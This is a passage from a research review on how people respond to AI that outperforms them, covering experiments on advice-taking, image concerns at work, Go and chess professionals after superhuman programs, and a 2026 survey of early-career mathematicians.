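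Others want some control over the result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

Advice also takes effort to consider, especially for people who already have an opinion. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight decisions about matters such as investments, credit cards and retirement. Each decision had two good options and several clearly worse ones, and the AI recommended only good ones. Participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right. One group's AI gave advice on all eight decisions, while the other group's gave advice on only six.

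In the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups, and it never recommended a good option they had already chosen. Among people whose AI had advised them every time, those who rated their own financial skills in the top 30% accepted 38% of the recommendations, and the rest accepted 73%. Some refusals were harmless because the person had already picked the other good option.

Other rejections left people with a worse answer. When the AI always gave advice, self-rated experts who had started with a poor option accepted the advice 57% of the time early on and 41% later. When the AI sometimes gave none, their acceptance of the advice they did get went from 61% to 67%. These figures come from only 182 decisions. The later 26-point gap between the two AIs was statistically significant, but the fall from 57% to 41% was not.

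Wolczynski and colleagues think that people who feel expert tire of reconciling the AI's opinion with their own. Those whose AI was sometimes silent reported about 20% less mental burden. But the researchers estimate that this reduction raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15 among self-rated experts. Other causes could therefore have contributed, and the researchers tested five alternatives but not a threat to self-esteem.

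One check counts against the self-esteem explanation. Among self-rated experts, the number of earlier disagreements with the AI did not predict whether they accepted its advice later. If contradiction hurt their pride, those contradicted most should have resisted most. But self-image does matter in some way, because the effect of the AI's silences depended on how expert people thought they were, not on how accurate they were.

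### Losing an imaginary poker tournament

Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2025), in *Can Superior AI Performance in Unrelated Tasks Reduce People's Willingness to Collaborate*, tested the effect of an AI's superiority directly by asking 797 people to imagine they had just finished a poker tournament. Their opponent was a human or an AI, and had done as well as they had or better. Participants then said how willing they would be to work with that opponent on an unrelated task.

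Asbach reports in his dissertation that people were more willing to work with the AI than with the human, whether or not the opponent had beaten them. But they trusted a superior AI less than one that was only as good as they were, and were less willing to work with it. They had less faith in its benevolence, integrity and even competence.

Using an unrelated task was a clever choice. When an AI beats someone at forecasting, she has a good reason to accept its forecasts, but hurt pride may also push her to reject them, and an experiment measures only the net effect. Skill at poker is weak evidence of skill at something else, so losing to an AI at poker gives her less reason to trust its advice on another task, and any resentment should be easier to detect.

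*Emotionless competition at work* (2025), written by one of the researchers for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, attributes the result to social comparison. On this account, people who feel inferior experience envy, self-doubt or a threat to their self-esteem, and withdraw from whoever caused it. This explanation applies Tesser's theory to a machine. The lower rating of the AI's competence fits it well, because winning should have made the AI look more competent, and disparaging a rival is a familiar way to protect oneself.

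However, the choice of poker may explain the other two ratings. Good players bluff, and an AI that bluffs better than a person may seem less honest and less kind even to someone whose self-esteem isn't threatened. Chess would have been better because both players can see every piece. The experiment also had no AI that played worse than the participant. Asbach left it out because nobody would promote such a system, but including one would have shown whether people dislike a superior partner or just prefer one at their own level.

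The larger problem is that nobody received any advice. Participants imagined losing to an AI and reported what they would do next, and they lost nothing by turning the AI down. A person might resent the AI that beat her at poker and still copy its answer when her bonus depends on it. At work, the AI is usually better at the task it is advising on, so its record gives people a reason to trust it as well as to resent it. The experiment can't show whether resentment would outweigh that trust, or how many correct answers people would reject because of it.

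### Self-threat when the stakes are high

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating uncertainty*, report four studies with almost 4,000 consumers. People were more reluctant to rely on AI agents for advice when the stakes were high, and the researchers attribute this to the self-threat people feel in such situations.

This is the largest body of evidence connecting self-threat to reluctance about AI, but the threat comes from the decision being made. Someone choosing a treatment for a serious illness may feel threatened by what could go wrong, even if the AI has never outperformed her. The results suggest that threatened people turn away from AI, but the self-esteem explanation also requires that the AI's superiority is what threatens them, which the results don't show.

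Other studies of threat also measure only what people say they would do. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reports two experiments with imagined workplace scenarios in which people who felt more self-threat were less willing to accept an AI's help. But some of the threat people feel from superior AI is not about themselves. The American Marketing Association's summary *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as Better Than Humans* describes four experiments in which advertising AI as better than humans made people feel that humanity was under threat. A customer could refuse such a product out of fear for humanity even if she is content with her own abilities.

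### When people accept wrong advice

Experiments from 2026 show that people can be very easy to mislead. If protecting self-esteem were a strong and general motive, it should be hard to talk them out of their own answers.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong. In the first four experiments, participants with AI could choose whether to consult it, and in the last, its answer appeared automatically. In some groups, participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

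| Experiment | People | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. Since the people with AI attempted more questions, some of them must have given up answers they would have got right without AI. The second experiment measured confidence, which averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

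Paying people for accuracy made them consult the AI less, on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in the second experiment and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the third. This complicates the consumer studies, because having just a few cents at stake made people more wary of AI. High stakes can therefore reduce reliance by making people more careful, without threatening their self-esteem.

Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their result with the usual finding that people move only about a third of the way towards advice. But their participants did not have to give an answer before seeing the AI's, so they had no public position to defend. Tesser's model also predicts little threat, because few people pride themselves on remembering details like the colour of a cartoon turtle. The experiments therefore show how readily people defer when their self-image isn't involved. The advice was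 also unusually bad, since more capable models often got these questions right, apart from the hardest one.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did have people commit to their own answers before getting advice. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four discussions, the model was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. The researchers then tested whether the model could change the participant's mind in the fifth.

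In the third experiment, the model argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which was the one each participant had been most confidently right about. Among participants who never learned the correct answers, the model persuaded 48% if it had been wrong on the earlier questions and 38% if it had been right, a difference that could easily be chance. Among participants who learned the correct answer after each discussion, it persuaded 21% if it had been wrong on the earlier questions and 67% if it had been right.

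The last figure is hard to reconcile with a strong need to protect self-esteem. During the first four discussions, these participants had twice been confidently wrong while the model was right, and had seen the proof each time. This was an upward comparison on a reasoning task, in which they had actually done worse than the model. If it had made them defensive, they should have kept the answer they were surest of, but two-thirds of them gave it up.

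The fourth experiment suggests the same conclusion. A language model with a perfect record changed people's minds on the last question 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one with a mixed record. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, so a perfect record gave them little extra influence. Jones and colleagues did not tell participants what kind of adviser they had, and 53% of those who talked to a person thought it was an AI. Those participants were about as likely to be persuaded as the ones who guessed correctly. This weakens the explanation suggested by Tesser's model, that people resist human advisers more because a person's superiority hurts more than a machine's. The language models also wrote messages about four times as long as the human advisers' messages, which may have made them more convincing.

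Self-esteem may still have played some part. Of the strategies advisers used, flattery was the most strongly associated with success, perhaps because it makes giving in less painful. But advisers weren't randomly assigned to flatter, so the flattery may not have caused the success.

Accepting advice doesn't seem to damage people's confidence either, at least on tasks they can share with the AI. In an experiment reported in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people wrote plans with or without AI advice. A quarter of the plans written after advice were more than 80% similar to the AI's, yet people who received advice were no less confident in themselves afterwards. Those who relied on it more tended to become more confident in both themselves and the AI. If accepting AI advice threatened self-esteem, we would expect them to have become less confident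 in themselves.

### Rejection in some people, deference in others

Threat could still matter a lot if it pushes people in opposite directions. Vohs and Heatherton threatened men's self-esteem by giving them an impossible test. Afterward, those with high self-esteem rated themselves above a stranger, and those with low self-esteem rated themselves below him. When an AI disagrees with people who feel threatened, those with high self-esteem should be inclined to think it is wrong, and those with low self-esteem to think it must be right.

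In a hypothetical study, everyone gives an AI's advice a weight of 0.45 before their self-esteem is threatened. Afterwards, people with high self-esteem give it 0.30 and people with low self-esteem give it 0.60. If the groups are equally large, the average is still 0.45, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the threat had no effect. Both groups could be worse off, because people with high self-esteem would reject more correct advice and people with low self-esteem would accept more wrong advice.

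Some findings are what we might expect if people rejected correct AI advice to protect their self-esteem. In Wolczynski and colleagues' study, when the AI gave advice every time, people who rated themselves as experts accepted about half as much of it as others did. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, the odds of being talked out of an answer fell by about a quarter for each extra ten points of confidence in it. Asbach studied 595 people who forecast product demand before and after seeing an AI's advice, and found that more neurotic people, who are prone to worry and tend to have lower self-esteem, used the advice more.

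But all of these results compare people who already differed, and none needs a threat to self-esteem to explain it. Confident people could keep their answers simply because they think they are right. To show that threat causes the difference, researchers would have to threaten the self-esteem of only some participants and find a wider gap between people with high and low self-esteem in that group. None of these experiments did that. The poker study varied the AI's superiority but offered no advice, and the studies that offered advice did not separate the threat of being outperformed from the evidence that the AI was good.

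Researchers could separate self-esteem protection from doubts about the AI and fear for humanity by adapting the 2015 studies of algorithm aversion to vary whose answer is at risk. After an AI had outperformed them at something they cared about, participants would decide whether its advice should replace their own answer or an equally accurate answer from a stranger. Doubts about the AI and any fear for humanity should affect both decisions, but only the first would require participants to admit they had been wrong. If losing to the AI made people with high self-esteem keep their own answers but not the stranger's, overconfidence could still be part of the reason, so the researchers would need to tell everyone how often each source had been right.

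## Do people use AI advice less when others are watching?

Suppose the insurance analyst's software records every time she replaces her own forecast with the AI's, and her manager can read the record. She now has two reasons to reject a correct AI forecast. Accepting it may lower her opinion of herself (a private threat) or her manager's opinion of her (an image concern). She can have either concern without the other. For example, she may not mind that the AI forecasts better than she does, but still not want her manager to question her value.

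Threats to self-esteem and concerns about image are easy to confuse at work because both lead people to override good advice, and work is rarely private. Software keeps a lasting record of who changed which answer, unlike a colleague's tip over lunch. One can also cause the other, since someone whose manager thinks less of her may come to think less of herself. To separate them, researchers can keep the task and the AI the same and change only who is watching. A threat to self-esteem should make people reject advice even when they are alone, while a concern about image should do so only when others are watching.

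An audience could also push people towards AI, because refusing to use it may look old-fashioned. And people may choose AI to avoid an audience. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes research in which human advisers could lose their advantage over AI if the client had something embarrassing to reveal.

### A video call with a stranger

In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) recruited 220 people in the United States to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. For each image, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could switch if the two differed. Almog truthfully told them that the AI was right 85% of the time. He paid everyone $7, plus $5 if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct, so they earned nothing extra just for using the AI.

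Everyone then had to join a one- to two-minute video call, with their camera on, to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half of them knew before they started that Almog would also use the call to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare that rate with the average. He was a stranger who knew them only by an ID number, and his opinion of them could not affect their pay.

People who expected the review switched to the AI's answer on 39.5% of images, compared with 44.0% in the other group. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 78.2% compared with 80.9%. Both differences were statistically significant, but their size is uncertain. The true difference in AI use could plausibly be anywhere from less than half a percentage point to almost nine.

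The extra refusals were hardly better than random. On their own, participants were right about 47% of the time, or 38 points less often than the AI. That whole gap must come from the 55% of images on which they and the AI disagreed. On those images, the AI was therefore right more often than they were by about

38 / 0.55 = 69 percentage points

If people had refused the AI's answer on another 4.5% of images at random, their accuracy would have fallen by about 3.1 points (4.5 × 0.69), only slightly more than the 2.7 points it actually fell.

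Both groups worked with the same AI, which outperformed both by the same margin, so any private threat from its superiority should have been about equal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that expecting a review reduces the use of AI advice. But that expectation explains only about a quarter of the refusals among people who had it. When the AI disagreed with them, they rejected 28% of its answers, compared with 21% for people who expected no review. Private threat, overconfidence and the other causes of algorithm aversion could each explain some of the rest.

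### Embarrassment, obedience or self-image

After the task, 42 of the 110 people who expected a review said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the 110 who did not expect one. This fits the idea that people worried about how they looked to others. But Almog does not report whether the uncomfortable people had avoided the AI, and some may have felt uncomfortable because they had used it a lot.

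Participants may also have tried to do what they thought the researcher wanted, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. Almog kept the wording neutral and showed each person only one version of the instructions, so that nobody could guess his hypothesis by comparing the two. He argues that wanting the researcher's good opinion is what he was trying to study, not a flaw in the experiment. That is reasonable, but the instructions said that a researcher would "assess" people's use of AI. Some participants may have concluded that they weren't supposed to use it too often, and held back to follow that rule rather than to avoid embarrassment.

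People who expected the review also expected to learn whether they relied on the AI more than others did. They might not want to know this even if nobody else found out. Almog compares his result to research in which people choose harder tasks to look expert or to protect their self-image, but his experiment can't separate these motives. A third group that expected to see the same comparison on a private screen would help distinguish them.

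Almost all of the effect came from the roughly 84 non-white participants, whose AI use fell by about 10 points, compared with about 1 point among white participants. Almog found no significant differences by gender or age. He describes this analysis as exploratory, and each group had only about 40 non-white participants, so the ethnic difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

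### When a job offer depends on it

It did not appear again in a larger experiment. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online job market, to do the same task for $10. He offered about 30% of them a second job at double the pay, guided by a human resources specialist's scores. The specialist would see every worker's final accuracy and, for two-thirds of the workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that Almog had told the specialist to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the task with the same AI.

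Those instructions gave workers little reason to hide their use of AI, but they still used it less when the specialist could see. They switched on 26.2% of images instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, which were no more accurate. These effects were almost the same size as in the first experiment, although a job offer was now at stake instead of a stranger's opinion. They were also similar across ethnic groups, so the earlier difference may have been due to chance.

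Half of the workers whose AI use was visible also read that the specialist knew about their strong record on Upwork. They reduced their AI use as much as the other half did, although this information should have reassured them if they were worried about seeming incompetent. Some later explained that the specialist would expect more of them, and that they had tried to meet those expectations by using less AI.

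To find out what workers were afraid of, Almog let them choose a compliment for their public feedback on Upwork. When the feedback would not mention AI use, 12% chose to be praised for confidence in their own judgement, compared with 26% when workers thought it would show whether they had used AI more than average. Almog concludes that people fear AI use will make them seem unsure of their own judgement. But he had also told the second group that heavy AI use might worry future employers and that the compliment could help with this. Confidence in one's own judgement is the most obvious answer to that worry, so the instructions may have caused some of the difference. Only about 30% of the second group said yes when he asked whether to leave out the information about AI use.

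### Do observers think less of people who use AI?

Almog's mathematical model shows how an expected penalty changes the best decision. Suppose *p* is a worker's confidence that her own answer is right, *κ* is the chance that the AI is right, and *λ* is the penalty she expects for switching, measured in correct answers. She should keep her own answer if

*p* > *κ* − *λ*

When nobody is watching, *λ* is zero, and she should switch whenever the AI is more likely to be right than she is. If she expects a penalty, she should sometimes keep an answer she thinks is probably worse than the AI's.

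To test whether evaluators penalize workers for using AI, Almog asked 93 of the workers he had rehired to score 20 other workers. They saw each person's accuracy and AI use, and earned more if the people they scored highly went on to do well. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a person's score by about 1 point, and each extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. At that rate, if the AI is right 85% of the time, a worker can expect a higher score from keeping her own answer when she is more than 49% sure of it.

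The workers in the main experiment gave up more accuracy than even this penalty would justify. If the specialist used the same weights, using the AI less raised their scores by about 4.3 × 0.36 = 1.5 points, but the lost accuracy lowered their scores by 2.7. They may have overestimated the penalty or been protecting something other than their scores, such as their self-image.

The penalty for following AI advice isn't necessarily prejudice. If two people have the same final accuracy, the one who switched to the AI's answer less often probably got more right without help. An evaluator might sensibly prefer her, although she would also have AI advice on the next task.

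People also judge clients who consult AI. *Offended by the algorithm* (Spassova and Palmeira, 2026) reports four experiments on how human advisers react when a client gets a second opinion from AI. Each had about 180 to 300 participants, according to *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026). Participants in the first experiment had worked as advisers, while those in the other three were members of the public who imagined advising on travel, finance or nutrition.

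In the travel scenario described in Monash University's *Revealed*, participants imagined spending an hour helping a client plan a trip to North America. The client then booked through another travel agent, either a person or an AI, but came back a few months later to book a new trip. Participants were less willing to spend time on the client if the other agent had been an AI. Across the experiments, participants also saw clients who had consulted AI as less competent and less warm than those who had consulted another person. Advisers lost motivation even if the client had used AI only for background information.

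Spassova and Palmeira found that advisers felt insulted because clients seemed to put them in the same category as AI, which they thought was much worse than they were. This is a concern about image, or what the client thinks of the adviser. It is nearly the opposite of the threat in Tesser's model, which comes from being outperformed. If advisers came to believe that AI was better than they were, the insult should fade, but upward comparison could take its place. Spassova speculates that the reaction will continue for that reason and because advisers' jobs are at risk. The participants only imagined the clients, and real advisers may be less willing to neglect clients who pay them.

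### How workers see themselves and how colleagues see them

A capable AI can make people look worse to colleagues without making them feel worse about themselves. *The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) showed 50 people four videos of a team meeting in which a talking AI device on the table advised the team lead. The AI gave either good or poor suggestions, and either waited for the lead to ask or kept intervening. Twenty-five participants who were supervisors in real life answered as if they were the lead. The other 25, who reported to a supervisor, answered as members of his team and rated him.

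The table shows self-efficacy and accountability (a sense of responsibility for the work), which are two parts of what the researchers call ownership. It also shows how motivating the lead's job seemed, based on combined ratings of variety, importance, autonomy and similar qualities.

| Measure and point of view | Poor AI, waits | Poor AI, intervenes | Capable AI, waits | Capable AI, intervenes |
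|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy (1–7), lead | 4.55 | 3.87 | 5.79 | 4.21 |
| Self-efficacy (1–7), team | 5.05 | 4.73 | 5.61 | 4.59 |
| Accountability (1–7), lead | 5.41 | 5.45 | 5.72 | 4.53 |
| Accountability (1–7), team | 5.92 | 6.00 | 5.37 | 4.16 |
| Motivating job (1–125), lead | 46 | 44 | 50 | 22 |
| Motivating job (1–125), team | 48 | 41 | 41 | 18 |

People answering as the lead felt most able when the AI was capable but waited for him to ask. If its superiority alone had threatened them, they should have felt less able than they did with the less capable AI. The job seemed much less motivating only when the AI was capable and did not wait to be asked, and direct ratings of how meaningful the job was followed the same pattern. But in that video the AI finished the lead's sentences, which would be humiliating from any colleague, capable or not.

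Supervisors and team members differed most clearly in how positive they felt about the lead's situation. A capable AI made the supervisors feel better about it and the team members feel worse. The supervisors described the AI as supporting them, while one team member wrote that the lead "doesn't seem to have many ideas or solutions himself". When the AI kept intervening, the supervisors' feelings about the situation worsened more than the team members' did, partly because some team members admired the lead for standing up to the AI.

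The sample of 50 people is small, especially for comparing the two points of view, with only 25 people in each. The comparison between AIs is stronger because everyone watched all four videos. Ghosh and colleagues also tested 16 outcomes for seven possible effects each, and five or six of those 112 tests would look significant by chance even if nothing had any effect. Many of the results are too strong for chance to explain, but chance could explain some of the differences between the lead's view and the team's. The participants also only imagined the job, so the study doesn't show how people feel after months of working with such a system.

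### Exhaustion and comparison with other people

A longer study followed real workers but did not measure how they compared themselves with AI. Savolainen, Osma and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison contributes to work exhaustion in the context of workplace AI use*, surveyed 2,109 employed people in Finland in autumn 2024 and contacted them twice more over the following year, when 1,680 and then 1,479 replied. People who tended to compare themselves with others were more exhausted by work (standardised coefficient 0.20). Frequent AI use was not significantly linked to exhaustion, and the link between comparison and exhaustion did not depend significantly on AI use in the main analyses.

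The comparison questions were about other people, such as how much attention someone pays to how she does things "compared with how others do things", so this result doesn't show that comparison with AI wears people out. A worker who compares herself only with ChatGPT would score low. The questions also don't measure image concern, since people can compare themselves with others without caring what those others think.

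The study also can't show that comparison came before exhaustion. Savolainen and colleagues related comparison to exhaustion in the same survey, not six months later, so exhausted workers may have started comparing themselves more. When a person's tendency to compare rose or fell between surveys, their exhaustion changed only slightly in the same direction (coefficient 0.02). Among people who compared themselves more than average, exhaustion rose a little more when AI use and comparison rose together. The researchers had not planned that analysis, and the result was only just statistically significant (p = .035), so it is a reason to ask such workers directly whether they compare themselves with AI, with colleagues who use it, or with both.

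## What happened where AI overtook the best human players and professionals?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes, and the survey of Finnish workers lasted a year. Professional Go and chess players have lived with superior programs for much longer. The game is central to how they see themselves, which makes it highly relevant in Tesser's terms, and the programs play far better than they do. Many people still play both games seriously, so being outperformed by a machine is not enough to make people give up an activity.

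### Go after AlphaGo

In 2016 the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol lost four of five games to AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. He retired three years later and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the number one player he would not be at the top, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He thought his one win was probably due to a bug in the program.

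That reason is about rank. Lee, like the insurance analyst, was as good the day after the match as the day before. Very few players could have had the same reason. A professional ranked 50th already knew of 49 better players, and AlphaGo added one more, but Lee had been among the few who could realistically aim to be the best.

Lee Sedol later explained his retirement differently. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, which draws on a 2024 interview with *The New York Times*, reports that he retired because he could no longer enjoy the game. He also said that people used to be in awe of originality, but that much of that had vanished since AI appeared. In another 2024 interview, covered in Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he said that AlphaGo had no rhythm and played so well that he felt alienated.

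Lee is unlikely to have felt close to an opponent he compared to a wall, so Tesser's model predicts a fairly mild threat to his self-esteem. He may have kept a high opinion of himself but lost what he liked about Go, which was the exchange with an opponent and the admiration for a new idea. But he gave these interviews five years after retiring, and people's later explanations of a decision often differ from their reasons at the time.

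Other professionals kept playing, and their moves are on record. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate a player's chance of winning after the move he actually made and after the move the program preferred. In simplified form,

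cost of a move = win rate after the program's move − win rate after the player's move

If the program's choice would win 52% of the time and the player's choice 47%, the player's move was five percentage points worse. The researchers generated 58 billion hypothetical game patterns to make these estimates, about 10,000 for each move.

Shin and colleagues found that professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody in the records had made before, and this novelty became associated with higher quality. The researchers suggest that the programs led players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

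This is hard to reconcile with general discouragement, because players who had lost heart would have had little reason to study the programs. But a program also scored the players' moves, so a player who memorises the opening moves it rates highest will score better even without understanding them. Lee compared learning from AI to looking at the answer sheet. The records also include only people who were still playing. If discouraged players tended to be weaker and left, the average would rise without anyone improving, although the departure of someone as strong as Lee would lower it.

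There is also no control group of professionals unaffected by the programs, so anything else that changed in professional Go at about the same time could have contributed to the improvement. The timing and the new moves make AI the most likely cause, but they don't show how the players felt.

### Chess after engines

Chess players have had longer to adjust. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue and accused IBM of getting help from a human player. The German sociologist Fabian Anicker points out that the suspicion was reasonable, even though it looks like a textbook case of explaining away a rival's success, because computers then calculated far better than people but had poorer intuition about a position. Anicker's *When machines take over* (2025) uses chess as a model case of what happens to an activity once AI is better at it. He studied forums,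 interviews and 271 hours of commentary on 11 top tournaments between 2013 and 2024.

People can no longer improve on the machine's analysis. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which convert a gap of *d* points into the weaker player's expected score per game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Anicker gives ratings of 3642 for the best chess engine (program) and 2882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak, the highest any human has reached. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, the 760-point gap implies an expected score for Carlsen of 0.012 per game, or two or three draws in 100 games. This estimate is rough because engines earn their ratings against other engines. Anicker notes that the gap is about as wide as the one between a decent amateur and the world champion.

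Chess players and commentators have accepted the engine's evaluation as the standard of good play. They rate games by "accuracy", meaning how closely the moves match the engine's choices. When commentators praise a move that the engine rates poorly, they often call it good "practically speaking" or "from a human point of view". The commentators at the 2013 world championship worked without an engine and could be wrong about a position that any viewer could check with one on a laptop. Since 2014, broadcasts have usually shown a bar with the engine's evaluation but not its recommended move, so millions of amateurs can see that a grandmaster has made a mistake before he realizes it.

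People kept playing chess after engines surpassed the best humans. Anicker describes more tournaments, larger prize funds and new online audiences. Players are becoming grandmasters at ever younger ages, and in 2024 Gukesh Dommaraju became the youngest world champion, at 18. Engines probably helped, because they give teenagers better instruction than any past champion had.

Anicker attributes much of the growth to video platforms, faster games and more dramatic coverage, so machine superiority alone does not explain it. Chess might have grown without superhuman engines, although the evaluation bar made live games easier for beginners to follow. Anicker studied people who were still playing, commenting or watching, which leaves out players who quit because engines had spoiled the game for them. He also did not measure anyone's self-esteem.

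### Why players still compare themselves with each other

A chess player can't judge how good she is by human standards from losing to an engine, because everyone loses to it. She can still learn something about that from beating a clubmate, as Festinger's theory predicts. Chess rules also bar engines from human games, so ratings and titles still rank players against other people.

Anicker also thinks spectators care about human games because they know the players care, whereas nobody thinks winning matters to an engine. Mistakes add to the drama. Some elite players choose moves that engines rate as slightly worse, to avoid positions their opponents have memorised. Anicker thinks this is why another study found that top players had become less precise in recent years. If he is right, their lower accuracy is partly a sign that people are competing harder with each other.

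However, players did lose some of the hope of discovering something true about the game, which strong chess players had when rival schools still argued over the right way to play. Engines have settled most of those arguments. People who played for the contest can carry on as before, but the loss matters to those who played to find the truth, because engines now find it first. Lee's comments about originality suggest that discovery was part of why he played, as it is part of why many mathematicians do mathematics.

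### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians had no rule to keep AI out when it began solving open research problems in 2026. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, conducted between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, who hold temporary research jobs after a doctorate. Most respondents worked in the United States. The table gives the survey's main result and other figures from its charts, as reported in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026).

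| Topic | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |
| AI solving a problem they had worked on | 33% very unhappy | 2% very happy |

Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems, and before a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Opinions may have changed since then.

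A falling chance of staying doesn't show that people think less of themselves. Some were worried about money, and one pointed out that $2,000 of AI use for a professor costs a university far less than a $40,000 postdoc. Others did not know how hiring committees would judge candidates once AI could reproduce the candidates' papers.

Even the drop in motivation could be a sensible response to risk. Suppose a problem takes a year to solve, and each month there is a 10% chance that someone solves it first with AI. The chance of finishing before anyone else is then

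0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

A student who would once have been nearly certain of getting the credit for a project now has about a one in four chance, so she may drop it even if she doesn't doubt her talent. One respondent had already lost the incentive to work on at least two projects for this reason.

The published figures can't separate the two worries. Since 77% felt less motivated and 76% expected a harder job search, at least half of respondents reported both. Brandenberger and colleagues did not report whether people with secure prospects were also less motivated, and they did not ask about self-esteem or self-efficacy.

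Some of the written answers do describe something close to a self-esteem threat. One mathematician had spent two weeks on a proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI immediately found a much shorter one. The mathematician was upset, stopped working out technical proofs and turned to more conceptual questions, a kind of retreat that Tesser's model predicts. Another worried that AI had "cheapened" papers that had taken countless hours. Dora Woodruff, one of the researchers, told *Scientific American* that a young colleague felt useless, according to *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), DeepTech's Chinese article on the survey.

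Other complaints do not depend on people comparing themselves with AI. Someone who had written up proofs discovered by AI thought the results were nice but was not proud of them, which suggests a lack of ownership. Someone else felt that skipping the struggle with a difficult paper made the next one harder, which suggests a loss of practice. These explanations also came up in the experiments on persistence, but here people were describing work they had chosen as a career.

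A few respondents were not much troubled. One "just wanted to know" the answers, whatever their source. Another, who mentioned their own "relative mediocrity" as a mathematician, thought it illogical to call mathematics beautiful and then quit because AI did it better. Like the Go player ranked 50th, this person had never expected to be the best, so they lost less when AI surpassed them. Relevance in Tesser's model therefore depends on why an activity matters to someone as well as how much.

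DeepTech reports that respondents chose deep understanding and beauty more often than solving problems as reasons for doing mathematics, yet AI's success at solving problems demotivates three-quarters of them. One respondent explained this by comparing a proof from AI to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Someone who walks across it has never touched the rock in the valley and doesn't know why the bridge had to be there. For this person, understanding a problem comes from solving it.

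### When AI changes what the job is

AI can also threaten people's professional identity, their sense of what their occupation is and what they contribute to it, even if they don't doubt their ability. Professors had several times sent one respondent AI-generated proofs to check, which the respondent found insulting because it "implicitly downgrades my role from collaborator to machine checker". According to DeepTech, more than half of the respondents would rather leave than have explaining and digesting AI's proofs become their main creative work.

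A respondent whose research involves a lot of programming had a more mixed reaction, feeling both motivated and demotivated. The respondent said AI was far better at writing code and had made their coding dozens or hundreds of times more efficient. But it also filled in many details they had not thought about, and the loss of control was sometimes depressing. Programmers who see themselves as people who get software built may welcome the speed more than those who see themselves as people who understand every line.

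Established mathematicians seem less worried. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" for him at this stage of his career and says he has used it to prove theorems, write software and proofread exams. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes conversations with more than 20 mathematicians, from incoming students to prominent professors, many of whom were optimistic.

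AI outperforms both professors and students, so the fact that professors are calmer suggests that job security matters. But one respondent remarked that senior researchers had shown their expertise before AI, while nobody would know whether a newcomer was clever. Either a tenured professor's salary or her record could therefore explain why she is calmer. *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026) invited mathematicians to describe their feelings about AI and their economic position, which could help to separate these explanations.

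When a colleague uses AI to outperform someone, the comparison can have the closeness that a comparison with AI alone lacks. In one case, a research group told a visiting graduate student about a problem it had agreed to solve with little help from AI. The student, whom the group had welcomed, then privately sent its leader an AI-generated proof. Members of the group found this unnerving, although they weren't surprised that AI could solve the problem.

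### Who answered the survey

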